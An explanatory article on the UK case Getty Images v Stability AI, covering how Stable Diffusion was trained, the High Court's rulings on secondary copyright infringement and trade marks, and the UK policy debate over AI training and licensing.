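# Getty Images v Stability AI and the UK debate over AI training and copyright law

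## The dispute and the copyright rules behind it

Getty Images, a picture library, sued Stability AI in the High Court of England and Wales over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, which was trained on photographs taken from the web without their owners' permission. On 4 November 2025, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed what remained of Getty's copyright claim and upheld part of its trade mark claim. Getty has appealed on copyright.

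The judge never had to decide whether training on copyright works without permission is lawful. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the judgment the first UK ruling on copyright and AI training, which is true only in a loose sense. Since late 2024, the lawsuit has run alongside a policy debate over the government's own attempt to settle the question by changing the law.

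### The parties

Getty Images, founded in 1995, licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites hold hundreds of millions of items. Getty owns some of this material, and much of the rest belongs to outside contributors, probably more than 50,000 by Getty's account, who license their work to the company. Each picture comes with a caption and other descriptive data. Getty says this makes the collection especially desirable for machine learning, which is plausible because an image generator has to connect words with pictures. Visitors to the websites see each picture under a grey Getty or iStock watermark, and only customers who buy a licence get a copy without the watermark.

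Getty Images does not oppose AI in general. In 2023 it launched its own image generator, developed with the chip maker Nvidia and trained on Getty's licensed stock library. In June 2026 it announced a deal licensing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to display its images (Gould, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, 2026).

Stability AI is an English company founded by Emad Mostaque and incorporated in November 2019. Its Stable Diffusion model is based on a method that academic researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, working with the company Runway, published in December 2021. Stability then gave two of the academics access to a computing cluster it rented from Amazon, outside the UK. The first public versions came out in August 2022. Anyone could download the model and run it at home, or use it through Stability's website, DreamStudio. By mid-October Stability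 reported more than 200,000 downloads, and Mostaque said DreamStudio had over 1.5 million users.

Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023. In a statement the next day, Getty Images (2023) accused Stability of copying and processing millions of its images for commercial gain. Getty said it had already licensed images to other technology companies for AI training, but Stability had never asked for a licence. The dispute was therefore about money and control more than the existence of image generators. *Getty Images is suing the creators of an AI tool*, published by It's Nice That, reports that Getty wanted an outcome like Spotify, which was built on negotiated deals with record labels and artists. The same article quotes Mostaque's view that Stability's images were "ethically, morally and legally sourced and used" and reports that he promised an opt-out for those who disagreed.

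Stability later accepted that at least some images from Getty's websites were used in the training. The number is still unknown because the judge made no finding on it.

### How training makes copies

To train a model is to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces, by exposing it repeatedly to data. For Stable Diffusion the data came from subsets of LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION published in March 2022. LAION-5B contains no pictures. It is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses, each paired with the caption that accompanied the image on its web page. Someone who wants to train on it has to fetch the pictures first, and from that point on copies accumulate:

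1. The developer downloads each image from its address.
2. The developer stores the downloaded images. Stability kept them on Amazon's cloud storage.
3. During training, the system retrieves the images and places temporary copies in the memory of the graphics processors that do the calculations.
4. A separate program, an autoencoder, compresses each image into a shorter string of numbers that keeps its main visual features and drops the individual pixels.

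The weights start as random values. The training software takes a compressed image, adds random noise to it, and uses the network to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. It then compares the estimate with the actual noise and calculates what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. It adds up these changes over a batch of images, adjusts the weights, and moves on to the next batch. After going through every image, it can go through them all again.

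A single photograph has little influence on the trained model. Training adjusts the weights for a whole batch of images at once, and the weights change most in response to features that many images share, such as the general look of a beach. The finished network mostly holds statistical associations between words and visual patterns.

Making a new picture reverses the procedure. The user types a prompt, and another program converts it into numbers. The model starts from random noise, estimates how much of it does not belong in a picture matching the prompt, removes some of that, and repeats this until an image emerges. The autoencoder then turns the result back into pixels. The model never looks anything up in the training images, and it can run on a computer that has never stored them.

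Stable Diffusion is too small to store all of its training images. Professor Brox, in evidence the High Court accepted, said that the full LAION-5B dataset takes up around 220 terabytes once downloaded, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. This difference does not rule out the model storing a few images. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can sometimes produce a near-identical version of a training image, which is known as memorisation, and that the main suspected cause is the same picture appearing many times in the data.

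The obvious copying happens on the developer's machines during training. The file that users later download is a different object and may end up in a different country.

### What UK law restricts

The main UK copyright statute is the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA). Section 16 gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to do certain things with a work "in the United Kingdom", including copying it. Anyone else who does one of those things there without a licence, with the whole work or a substantial part of it, commits primary infringement.

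Section 17 defines copying as reproducing a work in any material form, which expressly includes storing it electronically in any medium. Copies count even if they are transient or incidental to some other use. The definition plainly covers the images downloaded and stored for training, and it appears to cover the short-lived copies in processor memory too. A compressed version is also a copy if it retains the creative expression of the original, but the UK government considers it debatable whether the representations used in training retain it.

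Copyright protects the creative expression in a photograph, but not facts, ideas or methods, which anyone can use. A developer can therefore argue that extracting general patterns from millions of pictures takes nothing that belongs to the photographers. Even if that is right, it does not address the complete copies of the pictures that the developer had to make first.

The words "in the United Kingdom" are important in this dispute because copyright is territorial. The law that applies is normally that of the country where the copying takes place. Stability maintained throughout that it trained on the Amazon cluster, outside the UK. Getty eventually conceded that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that part of its case.

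The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who deal with infringing copies that others have made. For example, a dealer who ships pirated books to London from a printer abroad can infringe without copying anything. Under sections 22 and 23 of the CDPA, a person infringes by importing an "infringing copy", other than for private and domestic use, or by possessing one in the course of a business, selling it or distributing it. The person must know, or have reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. Primary infringement under section 16 has no such requirement.

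Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. It is also an infringing copy if somebody has imported it into the UK, or proposes to, and making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty relied on this second definition. It argued that Stable Diffusion's weights met the definition because making them had involved copying that would have infringed if done in the UK. It did not allege that the model contained its photographs. The High Court rejected Getty's argument, which is now the subject of the appeal.

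### The exception for non-commercial research

The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA) also has exceptions, which permit copying that would otherwise infringe. The closest to AI training is section 29A, which covers text and data mining and entered UK law in 2014, according to the University of Sheffield's guide *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of large amounts of material, and the term usually includes AI training.

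Under section 29A, a person with lawful access to a work may copy it to carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The sole purpose must be non-commercial research, and the copy must acknowledge the source unless that is impossible. Rights holders cannot prohibit this copying by contract. A researcher infringes copyright by passing the copy to someone else, or using it for any other purpose, without the owner's authorisation. A university team may be able to train a model under the section, but a company building a product to sell cannot, nor can it take over the university's copies. The section regulates the copies but does not mention models derived from them, which leaves some doubt about what may be done with such a model afterwards.

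Some developers also cite section 28A, an exception for temporary copying. It has several conditions, and images stored for the length of a training run seem to fit it poorly.

### Why the main question is still open

Under these rules, commercial training in the UK without a licence looks like infringement, because the developer makes copies, the law defines copying broadly, and the research exception excludes commercial use. UK law has no general exception for data mining and no equivalent of American fair use, a flexible defence that US courts apply case by case. The UK government's consultation paper *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats copying works to train AI models as requiring a licence unless an exception applies, and the government's 2026 report does the same for downloads made in the UK.

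No UK court has tested this interpretation. According to the 2024 paper, some developers believe existing exceptions already cover training in the UK, but rights holders disagree. Getty's case could have produced a ruling, but Getty withdrew the training claim shortly before closing submissions. To prevent misunderstanding, the judge required the later court order to state that the court had not ruled on primary infringement, as Montagnon reports in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

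Another test case may be slow to arrive, because the largest developers told the government that they train their foundation models (general-purpose systems that other products are built on) outside the UK, usually in the United States. The rules probably affect smaller British firms more. Many of these firms train existing models further on specialist data, and the UK government thinks they are less likely to be able to do this abroad.

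### The four options for changing the law

The 2024 consultation set out four possible responses, and the numbers have stuck:

- Option 0 would leave copyright law as it is.
- Option 1 would require an express licence for all AI training on copyright works in the UK, and would stop firms that serve UK users from avoiding the requirement by training in another country.
- Option 2 would create a broad text and data mining exception, open to commercial developers, with no right for creators to refuse.
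- Option 3 would create a similar exception for works to which the developer has lawful access, but would let rights holders opt out by reserving their rights and would oblige developers to be transparent about what they train on.

The government began by favouring Option 3. In March 2026 it withdrew that preference and did not put another option in its place.

### Timeline

- 16 January 2023: Getty issues its claim against Stability AI in the High Court.
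- 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025: the government consults on Options 0 to 3.
- 9 to 30 June 2025: the High Court hears the trial, during which Getty drops its claim about training.
- 4 November 2025: the High Court gives its ruling.
- 16 December 2025: the judge gives Getty permission to appeal, a date recorded in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*.
- 18 March 2026: the government publishes its report on copyright and AI.
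- Later in 2026: Getty asks the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK, as previewed in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

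## What the High Court decided and left undecided

Getty lost a much smaller case than the one it started. The original claim, which the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) calls broad and ambitious, challenged almost every stage of Stable Diffusion's development and use: the copying of photographs for training, the model's arrival in the UK, the pictures it produced, and the Getty trade marks that appeared in some of them. When the trial began in June 2025, the parties had a list of 57 issues. By closing submissions, Getty had withdrawn three of its claims. The High Court declined to comment on their merits because, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote, considering abandoned issues was no part of its task.

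### The claims Getty dropped

- Training: Getty had alleged that Stability copied its photographs in the UK to develop the model, but had no evidence that this happened there.
- Outputs: Getty had alleged that some of the generated images infringed its copyright. Stability had since blocked the prompts said to be behind Getty's examples, so Getty already had most of what a court order could have given it.
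- Database right: This separate right protects the investment that goes into assembling a collection of data. Getty's claim depended on the other two and could not continue without them.

None of these reasons bears on whether training on copyright works is lawful. Stability tried to get the training claim thrown out in 2023, before it filed a defence. The same judge refused, and the claim failed at trial for lack of evidence. Stability never asked for a declaration that it had trained the model abroad, so the judge made no finding about the location either.

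Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* says the outputs claim ended because Stable Diffusion was no longer capable of the infringing acts. That goes further than the judgment, which mentions only that Stability had blocked the particular prompts. Anyone who has downloaded the model can run it offline, where the filters on Stability's servers don't apply.

Getty can still pursue the training claim elsewhere. The judge acknowledged that it might have a case in the country where the training took place. A parallel case is already under way in the United States, where Stability says it trained the model, and Kershaw, a trainee at the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, expects AI developers to watch it closely for that reason. Nick Eziefula, a lawyer quoted in Simkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), listed the lawfulness of training among the central copyright issues that the UK judgment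 does not address.

### An "article" can be intangible

The only remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Getty claimed that Stability had imported into the UK and distributed there an "article" that was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Getty had to prove both points, and the court agreed with it on "article".

Stability argued that an article is a physical object. Model weights travel over the internet as information, which Stability said nobody can import or possess in the sense the Act requires. It cited a legal dictionary whose examples all use the word for physical things. Getty replied that people also speak of newspaper articles and the articles of a constitution.

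The judge thought that the word "article" means little by itself and that its meaning depends on the provisions around it. Sections 22 and 23 of the CDPA deal with an article that is an infringing copy, so she asked whether an infringing copy can be intangible. She relied on the definition of copying in section 17, which applies throughout the copyright part of the Act and includes electronic storage "in any medium". That definition covers a file in cloud storage, so such a file can be an infringing copy and therefore an article.

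When Parliament passed the Act in 1988, electronic storage meant media such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. The judge applied the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts normally read it in the light of later changes, including inventions that Parliament could not have foreseen. But the new facts must be of the same kind as those Parliament had in mind, and a court cannot fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done about them. The judge was satisfied that cloud storage is the same kind of thing as the older media, and that covering it serves the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners. She took some support from a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that saving a work to the cloud reproduces it.

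She described the cloud as having no physical form. This is technically imprecise, because cloud storage consists of physical disks in data centres. Her broader point was that the Act protects against copies in any medium.

Stability's other arguments did not persuade the judge. It relied on an earlier decision that importing means physically receiving goods in the country, but that case concerned a consignment of shoes and a different question of statutory interpretation. It also asked her to consider what ministers and members had said in Parliament while the Act was being passed. Courts do that only if a statute's words are ambiguous, obscure or lead to absurdity, and she found that none of these conditions applied. She added that if "article" covered only physical objects, authors would lose protection whenever people dealt electronically in electronic copies.

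This part of the ruling favours rights holders well beyond the AI industry because it extends secondary infringement to digital files. It may still change on appeal. Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expect the appeal to address the meaning of "infringing copy" and probably of "article" as well.

### An "infringing copy" must once have contained a copy

On the second term, Getty relied on section 27(3), which covers an imported article if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". Getty argued that the copying done in training was enough to meet that test, because the section does not require the finished article to contain a copy.

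Stability answered that an infringing copy has to be a copy. The weights have never stored the visual information in Getty's photographs.

Both sides relied on *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball*, a 2004 High Court case about a RAM chip, the memory in which a computer briefly holds the data it is working on. The chip had held a copy of Sony's copyright work for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that such a short-lived copy could make the chip an infringing copy under section 27. The chip was an article all along, and it was an infringing copy for as long as it held the data.

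Getty relied on Laddie's statement in that judgment that a court must look at the moment when the article is made, and that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition in the section". Getty argued that if an article does not have to keep the copy, it makes no difference that the finished weights contain no photographs. It also said its case was simpler than Sony's, because the photographs were copied as the model was being made, so the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed.

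Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read *Sony v Ball* the other way. The chip became an infringing copy when it received the data and stopped being one when the data was gone, which makes sense only if an infringing copy must contain a copy. Saying that an article need not continue to hold a copy implies that it once held one. Contrary to Getty's characterisation, Stability had never argued that the copy must be permanent. It accepted that a fleeting copy was enough, but said there had to have been one.

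The dispute had narrowed to whether an article is an infringing copy if making it involves infringing copies but it never contains them. The judge held that it is not, and called Getty's central submission "entirely misconceived". She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" during training.

Under the reasoning in *Sony v Ball*, if the training cluster had been in the UK and the copying unlicensed, the memory of its graphics processors would presumably have been an infringing copy for as long as it held photographs. But nobody shipped the processors to the UK. The weights file did arrive there, and on the agreed facts it had never held a photograph.

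The judge supported this reading with the wording of the Act. She rejected Getty's suggestion that the definition of "infringing copy" in section 27 left little room for looking at the rest of the statute. Drafters seldom choose a defined phrase as an arbitrary label, as another judge had observed in a pensions case, so the ordinary meaning of its words helps to interpret the definition. The ordinary meaning of "copy" was therefore relevant, especially in an Act that is largely about copying.

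She also asked which act was the "making" of the model. Getty argued that it was the whole process of training. The judge said that it could only be the production of the resulting file, because that file is what enters the UK. Section 27(3) fits Getty's argument quite naturally if making a model includes training it, since training involves copying photographs, but producing the file of finished weights involves no such copying.

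Getty's last argument was that the Act's purpose required it to cover models like Stable Diffusion, because otherwise people could avoid UK copyright by copying works abroad and importing the results. The judge replied that where a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover it. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because it comes close to assuming the answer to the disputed question of what Parliament meant section 27 to cover. According to Montagnon, when the judge allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025, she accepted that this was a question "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ".

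The ruling also depends heavily on what Getty conceded. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of the works in the case, so the judge did not have to decide whether a model that has memorised a picture contains a copy of it. Popple and Acton point out that the appeal also will not address whether Stable Diffusion stores its training images. Another rights holder with proof of memorisation could accept all of the judge's legal reasoning and still argue that a model is an infringing copy.

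### The findings that matter if Getty wins its appeal

The judge did not need to decide the rest of the secondary infringement claim after ruling that the model was not an infringing copy, but she did so in case a higher court disagrees with her about the law. These findings determine how much Getty would gain from a successful appeal.

#### Importation and distribution

The judge found that downloading the model onto a computer in the UK imports it. Stability had put the weights of version 2 and the later XL versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and she found many UK downloads, perhaps millions. Section 27(3) does not specify who has to do the importing, so it did not matter whether Stability or the user did it. She also found that Stability itself had distributed the model in the course of business, one of the acts that section 23 prohibits.

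When someone uses Stability's DreamStudio website, the model stays on servers outside the UK. The user sends a prompt and receives only a picture. Getty accepted that this involves no importation. The judge said that providing software remotely could not amount to secondary infringement, however the Act was interpreted, and that the same applied to the platform through which software developers buy access to the model.

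This may be the most important of the fallback findings for other AI companies. A company that trains abroad and lets UK users reach its model only through a website or an app would escape this kind of liability even if Getty won. Companies that let people download the weights, as Stability did, would be exposed to it.

The judgment is not quite consistent about which versions fall into that group. It includes version 1.6 among those that Stability distributed through Hugging Face, but says elsewhere that Stability has not published that version's weights and that the version appears to be unavailable for download.

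#### The first public versions

Getty could not hold Stability responsible for downloads of versions 1.1 to 1.4, the ones that made Stable Diffusion famous in August 2022, because CompVis had released them on its own pages on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. CompVis is the German university research group behind the underlying method.

Getty pointed to emails in which Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, asked investors to support "our" image model and discussed when "we" would release it. The judge thought this was how collaborators talk. CompVis controlled the pages, the licence named two of the researchers and their contributors as the copyright owners, and Stability's own announcements linked to the CompVis pages. She reasoned that linking to something shows people where to find it but does not amount to publishing it.

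Stability had paid for the computing and helped with the launch, but that was not enough to make it directly liable. Getty might have argued that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable, but it had expressly given up that argument in March 2025.

Stability did offer these versions through DreamStudio and its developer service, but users of those services never received a copy of the model. Together, the two findings remove the early versions from the copyright claim, so a successful appeal would affect only downloads of later versions.

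#### Knowledge

Stability called no witness to address what it knew or had reason to believe, and the judge relied largely on the company's internal messages. In June 2022, two months before the launch, staff including Mostaque discussed removing watermarks from the training data. They expected people to complain that the company had used their copyrighted work without paying, and one of them wrote that there would be "a ton of noise" whether or not the use was legal. In February 2023 an employee wrote that the company could not release any of the models it was then developing, because of problems that included copyright.

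The judge found that Stability knew or had reason to believe that the data came from the web without the owners' consent, and that some of it carried Getty's watermark. After the trial the parties gave her a diagram of the issues, which indicated that Stability would admit knowledge if Getty's interpretation of the Act was right. Stability is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by disputing knowledge if it loses the argument about the law.

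#### Ownership

Getty would still have to show which photographs it can sue over. For much of its collection it relies on exclusive licences from photographers, and it put a sample of its standard contracts before the court. The judge held that seven of them were exclusive licences and seven were not. Even an exclusive licence counts only if the photographer signed it, and the judge refused to assume that other photographers had signed because one had. Getty would have to prove this for each contract, which could be slow with so many contributors.

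Stability admitted that about 12.3 million items from Getty's websites appear in one of the datasets it drew its training data from. It did not admit to training on all of them, because filtering removes some images before training.

#### The missing finding

The judge did not decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* argues that the Court of Appeal will have to decide this if it accepts Getty's interpretation of "infringing copy", because the test under section 27(3) is whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. The question Getty dropped at trial could therefore return in hypothetical form, and the answer would do much to clarify how the law applies to training that does take place in the UK.

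### The trade mark claim

Getty had slightly more success with its trade mark claims. Stable Diffusion was trained on so many watermarked photographs that it sometimes added a Getty or iStock watermark, usually garbled, to a new picture. Getty said that this infringed its trade marks.

For each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one user in the UK had generated such a watermark. It ran experiments, but many used prompts copied from the captions on its own websites, and the judge gave these little weight because there was no evidence that real users write prompts like that. She gave more weight to complaints on the internet. One user had asked version 2.1 for a photo of two girls hugging, another for a Japanese temple garden, and both got Getty watermarks they had not asked for. None of these examples came from the UK, but she was satisfied that UK users would have had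 the same experience with the early versions.

Getty had no real-life examples for the XL versions and version 1.6, although people had generated billions of images with Stable Diffusion by then. Stability held more than 243 million images made by DreamStudio users, but Getty had decided not to ask for them, apparently because of the cost. The judge had little sympathy when Getty complained that the evidence might have looked different.

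The Trade Marks Act treats an identical mark on identical goods or services as an infringement without proof of confusion. A merely similar mark infringes if it is likely to confuse people. The results were as follows:

| Version | iStock watermarks | Getty Images watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4, through Stability's own services | Infringement: identical marks, and also likelihood of confusion | No infringement established |
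| 2.0 and 2.1 | No evidence of real-life use | Infringement: likelihood of confusion |
| XL and 1.6 | No evidence of real-life use | No evidence of real-life use |

The judge found that the Getty watermarks were not identical to the company's trade marks. In the clearest real-life example, "images" seemed to be spelled "imaiges", and the judge thought an average consumer would notice the extra letter.

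She was mostly concerned with confusion about licensing. People who understand image generators would rarely think that Getty had made the picture, but they might think that Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability for training. In October 2022, a user asked Getty whether he could legally use generated images with iStock watermarks, and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from the company.

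Getty also claimed that the watermarks damaged the reputation of its marks, because they might appear on pornographic or badly distorted pictures. Its lawyers had produced 19 watermarked images of a pop star in various states of undress, out of at least 1,000 images of her that the parties generated during the litigation. The judge rejected the claim because she had seen no evidence that a real user had generated such pictures or that they had changed any customer's behaviour. She also rejected the claim that Stability had taken unfair advantage of Getty's reputation, since users do not want watermarked pictures and tend to throw them away.

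The judge did not decide the claim in passing off, an older, judge-made rule against misrepresenting one's goods or services as somebody else's, or as connected with them. Getty had said that this claim would succeed or fail with the trade mark claim, and the judge could not see that it added anything. Users also see the watermark only after they have chosen to use Stable Diffusion, and it was unresolved whether passing off covers confusion that arises so late. Neither side took up her invitation to argue the point further.

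The judge described her trade mark findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They rest on a few example images, and she said it was impossible to know how many similar ones users had generated. She refused to award additional damages and later refused Stability permission to appeal. According to Montagnon, Getty also asked for a penal notice (a formal warning that disobeying a court order can lead to punishment), but the judge considered it unnecessary because Stability had given a voluntary undertaking.

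### Who answers for the images

The trade mark claim produced one ruling of wider interest, on who is responsible for what the model generates. Stability argued that this was the user, not the company, because the user writes the prompt and DreamStudio's terms of service make users solely responsible for the content they generate. It compared itself with Google, eBay and Amazon, which had persuaded the EU's Court of Justice in earlier cases that they did not themselves use a trade mark merely by selling it as a search keyword, hosting a seller's listing or storing a seller's goods.

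Under those cases, a company uses a mark only if it behaves actively and has direct or indirect control over the use. The High Court found that Stability met this test. It had chosen the training data for version 2 and the later versions and trained them from scratch, and it had taken responsibility for the early versions it offered through its own services. It could also have filtered out the watermarked photographs. Hany Farid, the computer scientist who gave expert evidence for Getty, explained that a user cannot get a picture of a dog from a model that has never been trained on pictures of dogs. In Photoshop, by contrast, the user controls every pixel. Stability's barrister conceded that he had overstated matters in saying the user was completely in control.

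Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark on their picture, and this settled the question of who controlled the watermarks. A user who did not ask for a watermark and cannot predict when it will appear has no real control over it. The judge concluded that only Stability had that control, even when people had downloaded version 2 and were running it on their own computers.

This finding is narrower than a general rule that developers are liable for everything their models produce. The judge distinguished unwanted watermarks from pictures that users deliberately made, such as pornography generated by getting round the filters, and suggested that a watermark on one of those would not be a commercial message from Stability. Her ruling also concerns the "use" of a trade mark, whereas copyright infringement depends on who has copied a work. Because Getty had dropped its outputs claim, she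 did not decide whether the user, the developer or both infringe copyright when a prompt produces a near-identical version of somebody's photograph.

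## The creative industries' position: no training without a licence

Organisations representing British musicians, authors, publishers, journalists and photographers mostly agree that anyone should get permission before training a commercial model on copyright works. They say UK law already requires this. The Getty ruling did not change their position, but they disagree about how much the ruling matters.

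### Two readings of the ruling

On the day of the judgment, Getty Images (2025) called the trade mark finding "a significant win for intellectual property owners". It also said the judgment set a "powerful precedent" that AI models and other intangible articles are open to copyright claims in the same way as physical ones. The judgment did set that precedent, but this was only half of what Getty had to prove, and Getty did not mention that it had lost its copyright claim.

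Getty was more convincing about the cost of suing. It had spent millions of pounds suing one developer and would now have to pursue the case in another country, which it blamed on the lack of transparency rules. If a company of Getty's size struggles to prove what a developer copied and where, a freelance photographer has little chance of doing so.

Some rights holders think the ruling was too narrow to change anything. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) quotes Catriona MacLeod Stevenson, general counsel of the Publishers Association, who called the judgment "hugely limited in scope". She said the case failed for lack of evidence, not on "fundamental legal principle". Her explanation is fair for the training claim, which Getty dropped, but wrong for the secondary infringement claim, which the judge rejected on a point of law.

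The London branch of the National Union of Journalists (NUJ) has taken encouragement from a German ruling against the music generator Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in The Freelance, its newsletter for freelance members, reports that a Munich court found that Suno had memorised songs, and says this "directly contradicted" the Getty ruling. The rulings conflict less than this suggests, because Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs.

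Others think the case exposed a gap that Parliament has to close. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper writes in *Copyright and AI* that "a gaping hole in copyright law remains". A British author or publisher who wants to sue an American developer must generally do so under US law, after registering the works with the US Copyright Office. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Gov't Says AI Training Opt-Out Is Out, Industry Says Threat Remains*, this difficulty is why many in the industry prefer clear legislation to more lawsuits.

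The creative industries can consistently say that the law is clear and that it has a gap, because UK law may well forbid unlicensed training in Britain while doing nothing about a company that trains in California and sells to British users. In evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), the Independent Society of Musicians said that the problem was "not the law's scope, but the lack of effective enforcement". Since the Getty ruling, scope has been a problem too, because even perfect enforcement of UK law would not stop the import of a model like Stable Diffusion unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the High Court.

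### The argument for permission first

The case for licensing has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training involves copying works, and the law already reserves copying to the copyright owner.
2. Creators and publishers bear the cost of making those works.
3. Models trained on the works compete with the people who made them.
4. Developers can buy licences, and would buy more if they expected the law to be enforced.
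5. Developers should therefore get permission before they train.

#### Copying

Creative industry witnesses unanimously told the Lords committee that UK law on copying for training is "absolutely clear", in the words of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of creative organisations. Two academic witnesses, Hayleigh Bosher of Brunel University and Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex, largely agreed.

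The experts were more cautious than the campaigners. Guadamuz said that unlicensed copying for training is "capable of constituting infringement". The committee concluded, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, that such copying "may" count as reproduction whether or not the finished model keeps readable copies. That caution seems right because no UK court has yet decided the point.

Bosher also argued that the government would not have considered a new exception if an existing one already covered AI training. This argument is weaker, because governments also legislate to remove doubt, and in its 2024 consultation the government gave the need for clearer rules as one reason to act.

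#### Cost

Copyright lets people who have spent time and money on a work charge others for using it. Rights holders see unlicensed training as taking the work without helping to pay for its creation. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* quotes Tom Kiehl, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, who wants people in the industry to work without "constant fear" that AI firms will take "the fruits of their labour".

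The sector also points to its size. The creative industries contributed £124 billion to the UK economy in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people, according to the Lords committee, while the AI sector contributed £11.8 billion in 2024 and employed around 86,000. The committee thought it "a poor bet" to risk the larger sector for speculative gains in the smaller one. These totals don't measure how much income creators lose to unlicensed training. The official definition of the creative industries also includes software and computer services, and some of those firms would presumably welcome looser rules.

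#### Competition

The committee's chair, Keeley (2026), writes in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* that AI-generated material is already replacing human work and undercutting paid commissions. Image libraries have reason to worry because, as Gould points out, they charge for pictures while AI tools generate them for free.

Training feels different from older kinds of mass copying because an image generator may leave customers with no need for a photographer. Search engines also copy pictures, but they do so to index them and may send the photographer customers.

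However, competition is not unlawful in itself. The Lords committee accepted that an output which merely imitates a general style will not usually infringe copyright, even if it takes work away from a person. Licensing would let copyright owners charge for the use of their work or refuse it, but it would not end the competition. Getty's own image generator, which was trained on licensed data, can also replace a commissioned photograph.

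#### A market for licences

Rights holders say that developers don't need a copyright exception because they can buy licences for the works they need. In a statement collected in InPublishing's *Organisations respond to government report on AI and copyright*, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which runs licensing schemes for publishers, says there is "no market failure". At the London Book Fair in March 2026, PLS launched the first stage of a collective licence for AI, under which many publishers can offer their works through one scheme.

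An exception would weaken this market because few companies would pay to license work they could legally use for free. Even the possibility of an exception may discourage deals. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and campaigner who once ran Stability AI's audio team, told Computer Weekly that the market will reach its full potential only when the government commits to existing copyright law.

Getty's recent deals with Perplexity and OpenAI do not show that developers will pay to train on pictures. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reports that Getty signed a multi-year agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company, days before the judgment. That agreement covers the display of Getty's pictures in search results, and the later one with OpenAI covers their display in ChatGPT. Getty's statement in 2023 that it had already licensed images for training is more relevant.

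It would be hard to find and pay everyone whose pictures are listed in LAION-5B, so a strict licensing rule would probably mean training on less material, at least for images. Many rights holders would accept that, and Getty's own generator suggests that training on less material is possible.

### Is learning the same as copying?

A novelist owes other novelists nothing for what she learned from reading their books. Guadamuz acknowledged the "intuitive appeal" of asking why a machine should be treated differently. If a model takes only general patterns from its training data, requiring a licence would give rights holders control over something that copyright is designed not to protect.

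Rights holders reply that a novelist can learn from a book without copying it, whereas a developer copies the whole work before training a model on it. The US Copyright Office, whose 2025 analysis the Lords committee cites, said that the comparison with human learning "rests on a faulty premise". It argued that people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while AI training makes perfect digital copies and produces models that can create competing works at "superhuman speed and scale".

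British rights holders have taken up this reply. In *MPA Welcomes House of Lords Committee Report Supporting Creator Licensing for AI*, the Music Publishers Association praises the committee for recognising the point about perfect copies and superhuman speed, though the wording is the Copyright Office's. Bosher told the committee that policymakers should avoid terms such as "learning" and "reading" because they obscure what the technology does. Guadamuz also came to reject the analogy as a legal test, partly because AI training happens on an industrial scale.

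US litigation gives the reply some support. A company needs a fair use defence only for acts that would otherwise infringe copyright, and US courts have had to decide whether that defence covers copying for AI. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that one AI company's copying to build its training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The information company Thomson Reuters won the case, with backing from American music trade bodies. The decision does not bind UK courts.

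The reply is a strong legal answer for training that takes place in the UK, but an incomplete moral one. If a developer could train a model without making a copy that the law recognises, the legal objection would disappear, but probably few illustrators or songwriters would be satisfied. Their deeper complaint is that a company can use their work, on a scale no human reader could match, to build a product that may replace them. That complaint depends more on the premises about cost and competition than on copying. It is a serious argument about what the law should be, but it doesn't establish what the law currently is.

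### What they want from Parliament

The various organisations' demands overlap heavily. Taken together, they want:

- **No new exception.** The government "must decisively rule out any copyright exception", Stephanie Reeves says in the British Copyright Council's *BCC welcomes recommendations of Lords Digital and Communications Committee report*. Jo Twist of the BPI, which represents the UK record industry, doesn't want "any kind" of text and data mining exception either. An opt-out would not win them over: Kiehl calls that model "impractical and unethical" in Music Week's *UK Music welcomes House Of Lords report*.
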